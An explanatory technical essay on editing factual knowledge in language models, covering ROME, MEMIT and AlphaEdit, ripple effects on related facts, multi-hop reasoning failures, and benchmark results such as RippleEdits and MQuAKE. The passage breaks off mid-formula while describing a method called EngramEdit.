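A typical weight-editing method starts from one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami", and searches for a small change to the weights that makes the model complete the sentence that way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing). Many later methods keep its basic idea but calculate the weight change differently.

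### Finding a layer to edit

In each layer of a transformer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. ROME changes one MLP in the middle of the model.

Meng and colleagues chose that target with an experiment called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record all its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model probably gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state was carrying much of the information.

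Over 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

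This supports the choice of layer less than it seems to. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found no correlation between where a fact appears to be located and where editing it succeeds. An edit can therefore work even if it isn't made where the model stored the old fact.

### Storing a fact as a key and a value

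An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's current state into a list of numbers k, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's state. ROME treats W as a lookup table, in which the key at the last token of "Lionel Messi" identifies him and the value holds the information this layer adds about him.

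To find the key k\*, ROME runs the model on "Lionel Messi" after a set of short random openings and averages the results. It then uses gradient descent to find a new value v\*, a list of numbers that it adjusts in small steps. If the MLP produced v\* at the end of his name, the model should complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Lionel Messi is a", so that the model still describes him as a footballer. The search includes no prompt about his league or his home.

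Only then does ROME change the weights. It solves for a new matrix Ŵ that maps k\* exactly to v\* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the new value minus the old one. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the edit away from directions that many of those keys share. The added matrix has rank one, so its columns are all multiples of a single list of numbers.

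Multiplying the added matrix by any other key k gives the change in that key's value:

change at k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edit therefore applies the same change to every key, scaled by that key's similarity to the edited key. The scaling doesn't depend on whether one fact implies another.

ROME does well on its own tests. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false edits, and tried 7,500 of them on GPT2-XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, the model gave the old answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. None of these figures measures whether the model drew the right conclusions from the new fact.

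### A worked example in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easier to follow if C is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The update then takes the form that Suresh and Hariharan (2026) use in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

This is the smallest change to W, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that stores the new pair. If all keys have the same length, the output for each key changes by the edited key's output change multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two keys.

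Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each. The first number in a value is the support for Paris Saint-Germain as the answer, and the second is the support for Inter Miami. Let the rows of W be (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), and let Messi's key be (1, 0). His old value is (1, 0) and his new one should be (0, 1), so the gap is (−1, 1), and ROME adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The keys here are made up:

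| Subject of the question | Key | Cosine with edited key | Value before | Value after | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Inter Miami |
| Kylian Mbappé | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | Paris Saint-Germain |
| The captain of Argentina's 2022 World Cup team | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | Inter Miami |

Mbappé was Messi's teammate in Paris and did not move with him. But his key has a cosine of 0.6 with Messi's, so his value receives 0.6 of the change, which is enough to put him at Inter Miami. Messi was the captain of Argentina's team, so the new fact implies that the captain plays for Inter Miami. But the key for that description is orthogonal to the edited key, so its value doesn't change. How much the edit changes a fact depends on how similar its key is to the edited key, and entailment matters only if the model happens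 to give logically related facts similar keys.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, and ROME estimates C from data, so the exact shares differ, but the problem remains even for rewordings of the same question. In the model GPT-J, He and colleagues compared subject keys like Messi's from original and rephrased prompts. The average cosine fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and edits to later layers also carried over less well to rephrased questions. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, though the second only reverses the first.

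A token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the key at the end of "Lionel Messi" is the same whether the question that follows is about his team, his league or his mother. The edit therefore changes this layer's output equally for all three questions, and the answers depend on how later layers use the new value. The search for v\* checked the answer about his team but not the one about his league, so the model may still name his old league. Its answer about his mother may change even though her identity doesn't depend on his team.

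Facts with several correct answers are especially vulnerable to edits, because the answers share both a subject and a relation. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which extended over Europe and Asia. An edit that replaces Europe with Africa can overwrite Asia too. Adding a sibling for the musician Prince could similarly erase the siblings already stored in the model.

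Some edits do change what a model says about related facts, but not always in a justified way. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to output that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model went on to write that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim is consistent with the edit but doesn't follow from it. They warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims without evidence.

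### Storing thousands of edits and protecting old facts

ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once in a method called MEMIT. Stack the keys of all the edited facts side by side in a matrix K₁, and the gaps between their new and old values in a matrix R. The change to one layer is then:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

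C₀ represents the keys of existing facts, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to preserve those facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize nearly the same objective. ROME must store its one new pair exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors on all its pairs, which lets it solve for a whole batch in a single calculation.

MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It edits the lowest layer first. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits made this way, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another. MEMIT requires the list of edits to be consistent, so no two edits may give different objects for the same subject and relation. But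 it doesn't add the changes that those edits imply, so a batch can change Messi's club to Inter Miami without including a change to his league.

Thousands of small disturbances add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by restricting edits to directions that existing facts don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and calculate a projection P with the property that, for any change Δ:

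(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The projected edit leaves the value of every key in the sample unchanged. In practice this holds only approximately, because real keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction, and the method treats directions where those components are very small as if they were unused.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose Mbappé's key is the only one in the sample. The only free direction is then (0.8, −0.6). If we leave out a term in AlphaEdit's formula that limits the size of the change, the matrix that moves Messi to Inter Miami without moving Mbappé has rows (−1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75). Mbappé's value stays at (1, 0), but the value for the captain of Argentina's team goes from (0.5, 0) to (1.25, −0.75), which supports Paris Saint-Germain more strongly than before. With thousands of dimensions there is usually more room to avoid such side effects. A larger sample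 brings a different problem, because it may contain facts the edit should change. If the captain's club were in the sample, AlphaEdit would protect the outdated answer.

AlphaEdit clearly limits damage better than MEMIT. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues found that the model ranked the new answer above the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On similar subjects that should not have changed, it was right 67.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. The unedited model scored 89.5% on these subjects, so AlphaEdit still caused a large drop. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these editing scores and found that AlphaEdit's performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. They note that the guarantee covers only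 the sample of facts from which AlphaEdit calculates the projection.

*SUIT* (2025) tested real models on questions that reach the edited subject through another entity, as in the example of the captain of Argentina's team. Across 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, it reports that models edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit answered none of these questions correctly. The models edited with AlphaEdit did answer every question correctly when it only used another name for the subject.

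### Predicting which facts will move

If geometry decides what an edit changes, it should be possible to predict the changes from measurements made beforehand. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, did this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for each weight, how much the probability would change if someone nudged that weight. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients for two facts x and y:

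GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

Two facts with similar gradients respond to the same weight changes, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of the other. At a single token, the gradient for W is the outer product of the key and a signal passed back from later layers. The cosine between two such gradients is therefore the cosine between the keys times the cosine between the signals. This means GradSim also reflects how the rest of the model uses the value, which the two-dimensional example left out.

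Qin and colleagues edited GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and measured how much more likely the correct answers to related questions became. This increase correlated with GradSim, with a coefficient of up to 0.85.

High gradient similarity also predicted some changes that no rational agent would make. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probabilities of the statement and its negation rose together almost linearly, and their gradients were very similar. The paper's abstract attributes this failure to low similarity, but its results show the opposite. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

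In a model trained on Chinese and English, gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a cosine similarity near zero. As expected with such low similarity, an edit in one language carried over poorly to the other.

These results are correlations, so they don't prove that gradient similarity causes an edit to spread. Qin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability for related facts that should have stayed the same. GradSim is therefore better evidence about which consequences an edit will update than about which related facts it will wrongly change.

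Later work has looked more closely at the facts an edit does not target. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) separates ripples to other facts about the same entity from ripples to seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents similarly. It predicts these ripples by comparing the model's internal states, which takes much less computation than comparing gradients. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures both key similarity and gradient similarity, and describes why a close connection between facts can help or harm. Editing one fact can also update the other correctly if the two should change in compatible ways, but the connection interferes if they should change in different ways or if only one should change.

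One response is to use logical rules from outside the model to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it, as *ChainEdit* (2025) does. This can work when the rule is available, like "a player plays in his club's league", but it doesn't help much with consequences that are only probable, such as where Messi lives.

### Why two-step questions fail

A model doesn't need to store all the consequences of a fact if it can work them out when asked. To answer "Which league does Messi's team play in?", it could first recall Inter Miami and then recall that club's league. In direct mode, the model has to do both steps inside its layers, without writing anything down between them.

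Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this process with questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The entity in the middle, here John Lennon, is called the bridge. They copied the model's internal states into a separate prompt that instructs it to describe what each one represents. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first became readable at the end of "Imagine", at around layer 8 on average. The final answer, Yoko Ono, appeared at the end of the question, at around layer 17.

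The order matters because information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. If the model recalls the bridge too late, the layers that could have recalled the second fact have already run. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that the model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one so that the model could process it again. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one of the many layer combinations they tried produced the right answer, which shows only that a correction was possible.

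An edit can create the same problem. If ROME stores Messi's new club in a late layer, "Inter Miami" appears only after the layers that could have looked up its league. An early layer would suit this question, but a late one suits questions in which the edited fact is the second step. He and colleagues found this pattern when they edited GPT-J one layer at a time:

| Layers edited | Correct when the edited fact comes first | Correct when it comes second | Average |
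|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% |

The last row shows the paper's remedy, redundant editing, which stores copies of the fact in several layers. It raised average accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, to nearly double the score for the best single layer. But the whole gain came from questions where the edited fact is the second step, so the answer is the edited object itself. Accuracy fell when the edited fact came first and the model had to reason from it.

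Side effects suggest that some of the gain came from the model repeating the new object too readily. On CounterFact's similar subjects, the score for keeping the right answer dropped from 76.3% when only layer 5 was edited to 17.0% when all six layers were, and the model's writing became much more repetitive. On questions where the edited fact comes first, He and colleagues found that the bridge pushed the right answer out of first place in 3.2% of the relevant cases before editing, 29.8% after one edit and 55.8% after six.

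They suggest this happens because ROME adds a strong new signal without erasing the old one. In 46% of cases, the old answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens after the edit. On this evidence, ROME mostly skips giving up the old belief, the first step of the Levi identity.

Shi (November 2026) locates the fault more precisely in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, which studies edits made by further training on a sentence and its paraphrases. After these edits, models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time, and the original models already knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second reasoning step. Yet Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 30% of questions that required reasoning from an edited fact, compared with 54% of the same kind of question about its original facts.

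Shi argues that the model can still take the second step, but that the edit writes the new fact in the wrong form. Training on "Messi plays for Inter Miami" teaches the model to produce the words "Inter Miami" near its last layers. The second step instead requires a representation of the club in the middle layers, at the end of the phrase "Messi's team". After Qwen2.5-7B was edited, the state at that position was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit. These figures were measured near the end of the range of layers that the second step uses.

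To test the explanation, Shi replaced only that state with the one the original model has when it reads the new entity's name in an ordinary sentence. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the state improved the answers.

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, builds the repair into the training. Write h for the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "Messi's team", and e for the original model's state at the end of "This is about Inter Miami". The method adds a penalty for the distance between them:

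L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

A second penalty discourages changes to the states for a few other subjects, such as other players' teams. With these additions, accuracy on questions that require reasoning from the edited fact rose from 30% to 71%, above the 54% the model scored with its original knowledge. LEGIBLE does not train on two-step questions, so the model must be combining the new fact with its existing knowledge.

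The geometry of the model's representations still determines what an edit changes, but an editor who knows which representation the next step needs can target it. The method still causes collateral changes: the model kept only 66% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation. A correct bridge also doesn't help when the model answers a question without using it. For example, a model that learned "Messi plays in Ligue 1" as a separate fact may keep recalling it directly instead of deriving the league from his team.

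Another way around the problem is to have the model reason in writing. If it writes "Inter Miami" in its reasoning trace, it then processes those words from the first layer up, like any other text. That should put the bridge in the right form, although edited models have often done poorly on step-by-step questions too.

### Whether a model has learned to revise its beliefs

A person who hears about Messi's transfer can infer the changes to his league and home. Hase and colleagues doubt that a language model has learned a general way of revising its beliefs that an edit could trigger, because nothing in its training required it to reconcile new facts with old ones. They grant that if a model can hold coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights should correspond to the revised beliefs. But many settings make "Inter Miami" the likely completion of one sentence, and nothing in a few steps of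 gradient descent favors the ones that also change the league and leave facts about his mother unchanged.

In their experiment, they trained a small, 83-million-parameter model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For instance, where a person studied affects their probable occupation. They then edited single facts and compared the model's answers with those of a Bayesian agent given the same information. The model learned every edited fact, but when an edit should have changed its answer about a dependent fact, it gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

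One edit changed the university where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model didn't update her occupation. It also assigned a high probability to the new fact when it was stated on its own, but not when the sentence ended in "is true".

A larger model might do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. The small one had memorised over 90% of the facts in its world but hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so its beliefs were incoherent before anyone edited them.

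There is evidence on the other side that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources during further training. But this concerns how much weight they give new information, which is a different ability from working out what the information implies. Other research found that models often rely on poor signals when judging whether a retrieved document is trustworthy.

Shi's results are a better reply, at least for questions that chain facts together. If the edit puts the new club in the right form, the model can derive the league when asked, using the same process it uses for its other knowledge, so it doesn't need a separate process for revising beliefs. This won't work as well for Messi's home, because the model probably has a direct memory of where he lives, and the transfer only makes the old answer less likely to be true. Something has to weaken that memory, and neither putting the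 club in the right form nor making a rank-one change is designed to do that.

Researchers may also be able to train an update mechanism deliberately. *PropMEND* (2025) trains a hypernetwork, a second network that edits the first one's weights, so that each edit also changes the answers to related questions. The argument from Hase and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it concerns models without such training. Their argument also applies most clearly to edits that use a single sentence. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated texts that treat the new fact as true, and these texts can also present the fact's consequences.

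## How far weight edits spread in tests

A model edited to name Messi's new club can still place him in the French league. Early tests of editing methods would have missed this error because they covered only the edited fact, rewordings of it and facts about other subjects. In 2023 and 2024, three research groups built tests of what should follow logically from an edit. The models they edited are old or very small, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the test designs.

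### Six kinds of ripple effect

Cohen and colleagues called their test set RippleEdits. They give its size as 5,000 edits, though the three groups they describe add up to 4,000. Half of those are true facts that had recently entered Wikidata, a public database of facts. The rest are false: 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average, and every question is within two steps of the edited fact. The questions fall under six criteria, illustrated here by an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

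| Criterion | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Apply the logical rules of the relation | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Apply the edit when the question reaches the subject through another entity | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
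| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Keep other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep the subject's other facts | Prince's mother is still the same person |

In the Messi example, the question about his league falls under Compositionality I, and the question about the captain of Argentina's team falls under Compositionality II.

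The researchers chose 54 relations and decided by hand which of them depend on which. For example, changing someone's mother should also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. They then wrote a rule for calculating each new answer. Before scoring a method, they dropped failed edits and any question that relied on a fact the model couldn't recall before the edit, so a low score can't be due to either. This filter removed many questions for weak models. It kept 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 XL, and 94% of those about popular subjects for GPT-3.

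Three weight-editing methods took the test on GPT-2 XL. Besides ROME and MEMIT, there was MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes. Their average scores across the three groups of edits were:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
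| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The last column is perhaps the most worrying. The model answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, and the right answers hadn't changed, but after the edit it got more than 60% of them wrong. Tests that look for side effects only in facts about other subjects would not detect this damage.

Weight edits averaged between 38% and 66% across all the models. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but did much worse on logical consequences when the subject was well known. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical consequences for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. ROME also did better on larger models, so the GPT-2 figures may not apply to today's models.

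The researchers then left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This method had the best overall scores in the study. On the edits to random subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 82.5% with the added sentence and 48.7% with ROME. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 81.0% with the added sentence and 58.3% with ROME. The researchers compared only ROME with the prompt on the same models, and no other weight edit, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had too few usable edits under the prompt.

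However, ROME scored higher than the prompt on Compositionality I for recent facts on GPT-NeoX, at 54.3% compared with 29.0%. With the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 82.8% on recent facts but got only 33.3% of the logical consequences right, partly because it often declined to answer.

The two approaches also failed differently. In a sample of 200 errors by LLaMA after ROME edits, 20.5% repeated the old answer, 45% were refusals such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong or irrelevant. With the prompt, 71% were refusals and 18% were wrong or irrelevant. A model that answers "unknown" has at least given up the outdated belief, so the prompt's errors are less harmful for many purposes.

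RippleEdits scores answers leniently, counting one as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the model's first 20 tokens, even if the old name does too. It also doesn't test whether an edit affects the model's answers about distant facts, such as the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France.

### Chains of two to four facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains in *MQUAKE*. One of their questions is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The true answer is Emeryville, California, because Andrew Stanton created the film character WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits make the engineer James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The edited model should then answer "Beijing" by combining both edits with the unedited fact about Watt's employer.

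The main set consists of 9,218 such questions, each with two to four steps and one to four edits. The researchers sampled the chains from Wikidata and kept only those whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. They ran their experiments on 3,000 of the questions, and these are the results for GPT-J when they made the edits for one question at a time:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, direct answer | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
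|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (scored on the old answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After editing with ROME, the model could state every fact in the chain separately for 84.6% of the questions but answered only 7.4% correctly, so poor recall doesn't explain the low score. The unedited model also knew every fact, and it answered only 40.5% correctly. Much of the difficulty is therefore in chaining facts, and the fair measure of an edit is how far accuracy drops from 40.5%.

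These scores can overstate a model's accuracy on individual phrasings, because ChatGPT wrote three phrasings of each question and a model passes if it gets any one of them right. If the model edited with ROME got only one phrasing right in every question it passed, its accuracy on individual phrasings would be about 2.5%, a third of its 7.4% score. The unedited model's accuracy could be anywhere between 13.5% and 40.5%. A model that correctly answers "Beijing" to one phrasing but "Emeryville" to the other two gets full credit, though one correct answer in three is far below a threshold for belief such as 0.8.

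The original set of 3,000 questions also included edits that contradicted those belonging to other questions, which affected tests of many edits at once. For example, one question might move the University of Glasgow to Beijing while another moves it to Rome. A model can satisfy either edit, but it can't consistently satisfy both. Henry Zhong of Rice University pointed out the problem, and in September 2024 the researchers released a corrected set in which each pair of subject and relation has at most one new object. Low scores for large batches of edits on the earlier version may be partly due to questions that no consistent model could have passed.

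The scores in the table come from the corrected set. On that set, MEMIT's accuracy with written reasoning still fell from 11.8% to 5.4% when the researchers made the edits for all 3,000 questions at once. Zhong and colleagues got better results with an edit store.

A second set, MQuAKE-T, contains 1,868 questions about real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. True updates were no easier to reason from when the model answered directly. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled every new fact but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly, down from 34.3% before editing.

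### Comparison with an exact Bayesian agent

RippleEdits and MQuAKE test consequences that are certain given the edit and the other facts. Messi's move to Miami makes it only probable that he lives in the United States, and neither test provides that probability. Hase and colleagues addressed this by using their artificial world, in which the correct probabilities can be calculated.

They took names and relations from Wikidata and set up five dependencies between relations, such as education affecting occupation and place of birth affecting citizenship. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture", and varied some of the objects to make the evidence noisy. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on this text, and the Bayesian agent counted the same sentences.

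The agent starts by acting as if it had already seen each possible object once. Its probability for object o, given subject s and relation r, is:

P(o | s, r) = (1 + number of sentences "s r o") / (number of possible objects + number of sentences beginning "s r")

Suppose there are five universities and ten sentences about where Green studied, eight naming university A and two naming B. The agent gives A a probability of 9/15, or 0.6. University C, which no sentence mentions, gets 1/15, or about 0.07. The edit changes Green's university to C. The agent treats this as many new sentences naming C, either 1,000 or the smallest number that brings the probability of C to 0.95 (here, 265). With 1,000, the probability of C rises to 1,001/1,015, or about 0.99.

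To find Green's occupation, the agent averages over the places he might have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

It gets the first term by counting the occupations of everyone linked to each university. If 60% of C's students become architects and 10% of other universities' students do, the probability that Green is an architect should rise from 0.13 to 0.59.

The researchers edited the language model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change to its MLP layers, which earlier work had found competitive with ROME. Over all the test cases, its accuracy on the dependent fact fell from 93% to 76%. Most edits left the most likely answer to the dependent question unchanged, so a model could score well by never updating its answer. Where the answer should have changed, accuracy was 1%. In those cases, the average gap between the model's probability for the dependent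 fact and the Bayesian one grew from 0.34 to 0.59, while for the edited fact it shrank from 0.20 to 0.04.

The standard is strict because the formula for Green's occupation leaves out sentences about Green's own occupation. That is correct in this world, where the generator picks the occupation in each sentence according to the university. In ordinary life, someone who had read many times that Green was a film producer would still believe it after learning that he had studied at a different university. A model that keeps a memorised occupation is therefore wrong by this standard, but its mistake is understandable.

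Another limitation is that the model is small. A larger one might do better, since ROME got better results on larger models in RippleEdits. The 1% result shows that a model can learn an edit perfectly and still almost never draw the probable conclusion, but it doesn't measure how often current models fail to draw it.

### Weight edits on newer models

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the multi-hop test on newer models as part of a study of malicious edits. Its results suggest that recall of an edited fact is a poor guide to whether a model can reason from it. On Llama 3 8B, ROME achieved 100% recall of the edited facts but raised multi-hop accuracy only from 15.6% to 21.0%. MEMIT achieved 92.0% recall and 16.1% multi-hop accuracy. IKE, which puts the new fact and some worked demonstrations in the prompt, had only 55.9% recall but answered 30.1% of the multi-hop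 questions correctly.

WISE trains a separate set of weights for the edits and uses them only when a question seems relevant to those edits. It had the best score on Llama 3, 47.9%, but on Mistral 7B it scored 25.7%, just above ROME's 24.3%.

Scores were higher on MQuAKE-T, which tests real updates. ROME reached 45.6% with Llama 3 and 43.8% with Qwen2.5 7B. Mao and colleagues conclude that models more readily accept plausible changes. A simpler explanation may be that the models' training data already included some of the answers. The changes in MQuAKE-T had all happened by April 2023. Zhong and colleagues left the model Vicuna out of this test in 2023 because its training data probably included them, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are newer than Vicuna.

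Some of the apparent progress in editing also comes from easy tests. In teacher forcing, a common procedure, the evaluator supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts the next token. A model can get credit for "Miami" after the evaluator has supplied "Inter". In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let models write freely and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. After a sequence of 1,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 61.0% of the time. AlphaEdit's developers had reported 98.9%, but on an easier test that counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. In the free-writing test, AlphaEdit scored 18.7% on ZsRE, another set of questions, and MEMIT scored below 1% on both sets.

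Li and colleagues' method, also called EtCon, has two stages. In the first, the unedited model writes a reasoning trace for each question. The researchers replace its final answer with the new one and discard traces that don't fit. They then train a few MLP layers on the rest, limiting how far each edit can shift the model's predictions. In the second stage, the model writes several complete responses to each question, and reinforcement learning favors those that reach the new answer and don't contradict themselves.

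With both stages, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer on ZsRE 73.5% of the time. The second stage also helped models edited by other methods. It raised the score after ordinary fine-tuning from 16.6% to 62.9%, but raised an unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Li and colleagues infer that the first edit had stored the fact and the second stage taught the model to use it. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't settle it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes produces, and an unedited model almost never produces the new one.

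Consequences remained hard even for EtCon. This is how it did on MQuAKE questions that involve a single edit:

| Model | Edited facts recalled | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (scored on the old answers) | – | 69.1% | 36.2% | 85.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4% | 13.9% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| EtCon | 54.1% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 33.3% |

EtCon is clearly better than AlphaEdit, but it still leaves the model with less than half its original accuracy at every length, partly because the model recalled only 54.1% of the edits. Shi's November 2026 result is considerably higher, at 71% on questions that require reasoning from an edited fact, but the two studies used different questions and Shi didn't make a thousand edits in a row.

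### What written reasoning adds after an edit

Zhong and colleagues got GPT-J to reason in writing by showing it short examples, such as "Nissan 200SX was created by Nissan. Nissan is located in the country of Japan." The overall gain for ROME, from 7.4% to 19.9%, hides a large difference between short and long chains:

| Chain length | Before editing, with reasoning | After ROME, with reasoning |
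|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 39.5% | 37.3% |
| Three steps | 31.1% | 10.0% |
| Four steps | 52.4% | 7.7% |

Written reasoning nearly made up for the edit's failure to spread on questions with two steps, where the edited model did almost as well as the original, but not on questions with three or four. The longer chains also contain more edits, and ROME's accuracy fell from 26.5% on questions with two edits to 8.2% with three and 5.0% with four. Questions with three or four edits always have long chains, so these results can't separate the effect of chain length from the effect of the number of edits.

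Reasoning also helped with real updates. On MQuAKE-T, it raised MEND's score from 16.0% to 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. Fine-tuning's score rose only from 0.0% to 0.2%, presumably because fine-tuning had stored fewer than a fifth of the new facts.

A recent change in how some models store knowledge makes the reasoning trace even more useful. Models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have a conditional memory, a large table of learned vectors that the model looks up by n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens). *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) edits this table and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

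Suppose that each word is one token and the input is "the club of Lionel Messi". At "Messi", the model looks up the vectors for "Lionel Messi" and "of Lionel Messi" and uses both. Like ROME, EngramEdit first finds a change to the model's internal state that would produce "Inter Miami". It does this over several wordings of the request, because each wording can bring up different n-grams. It then divides the change among the vectors by solving:

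U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

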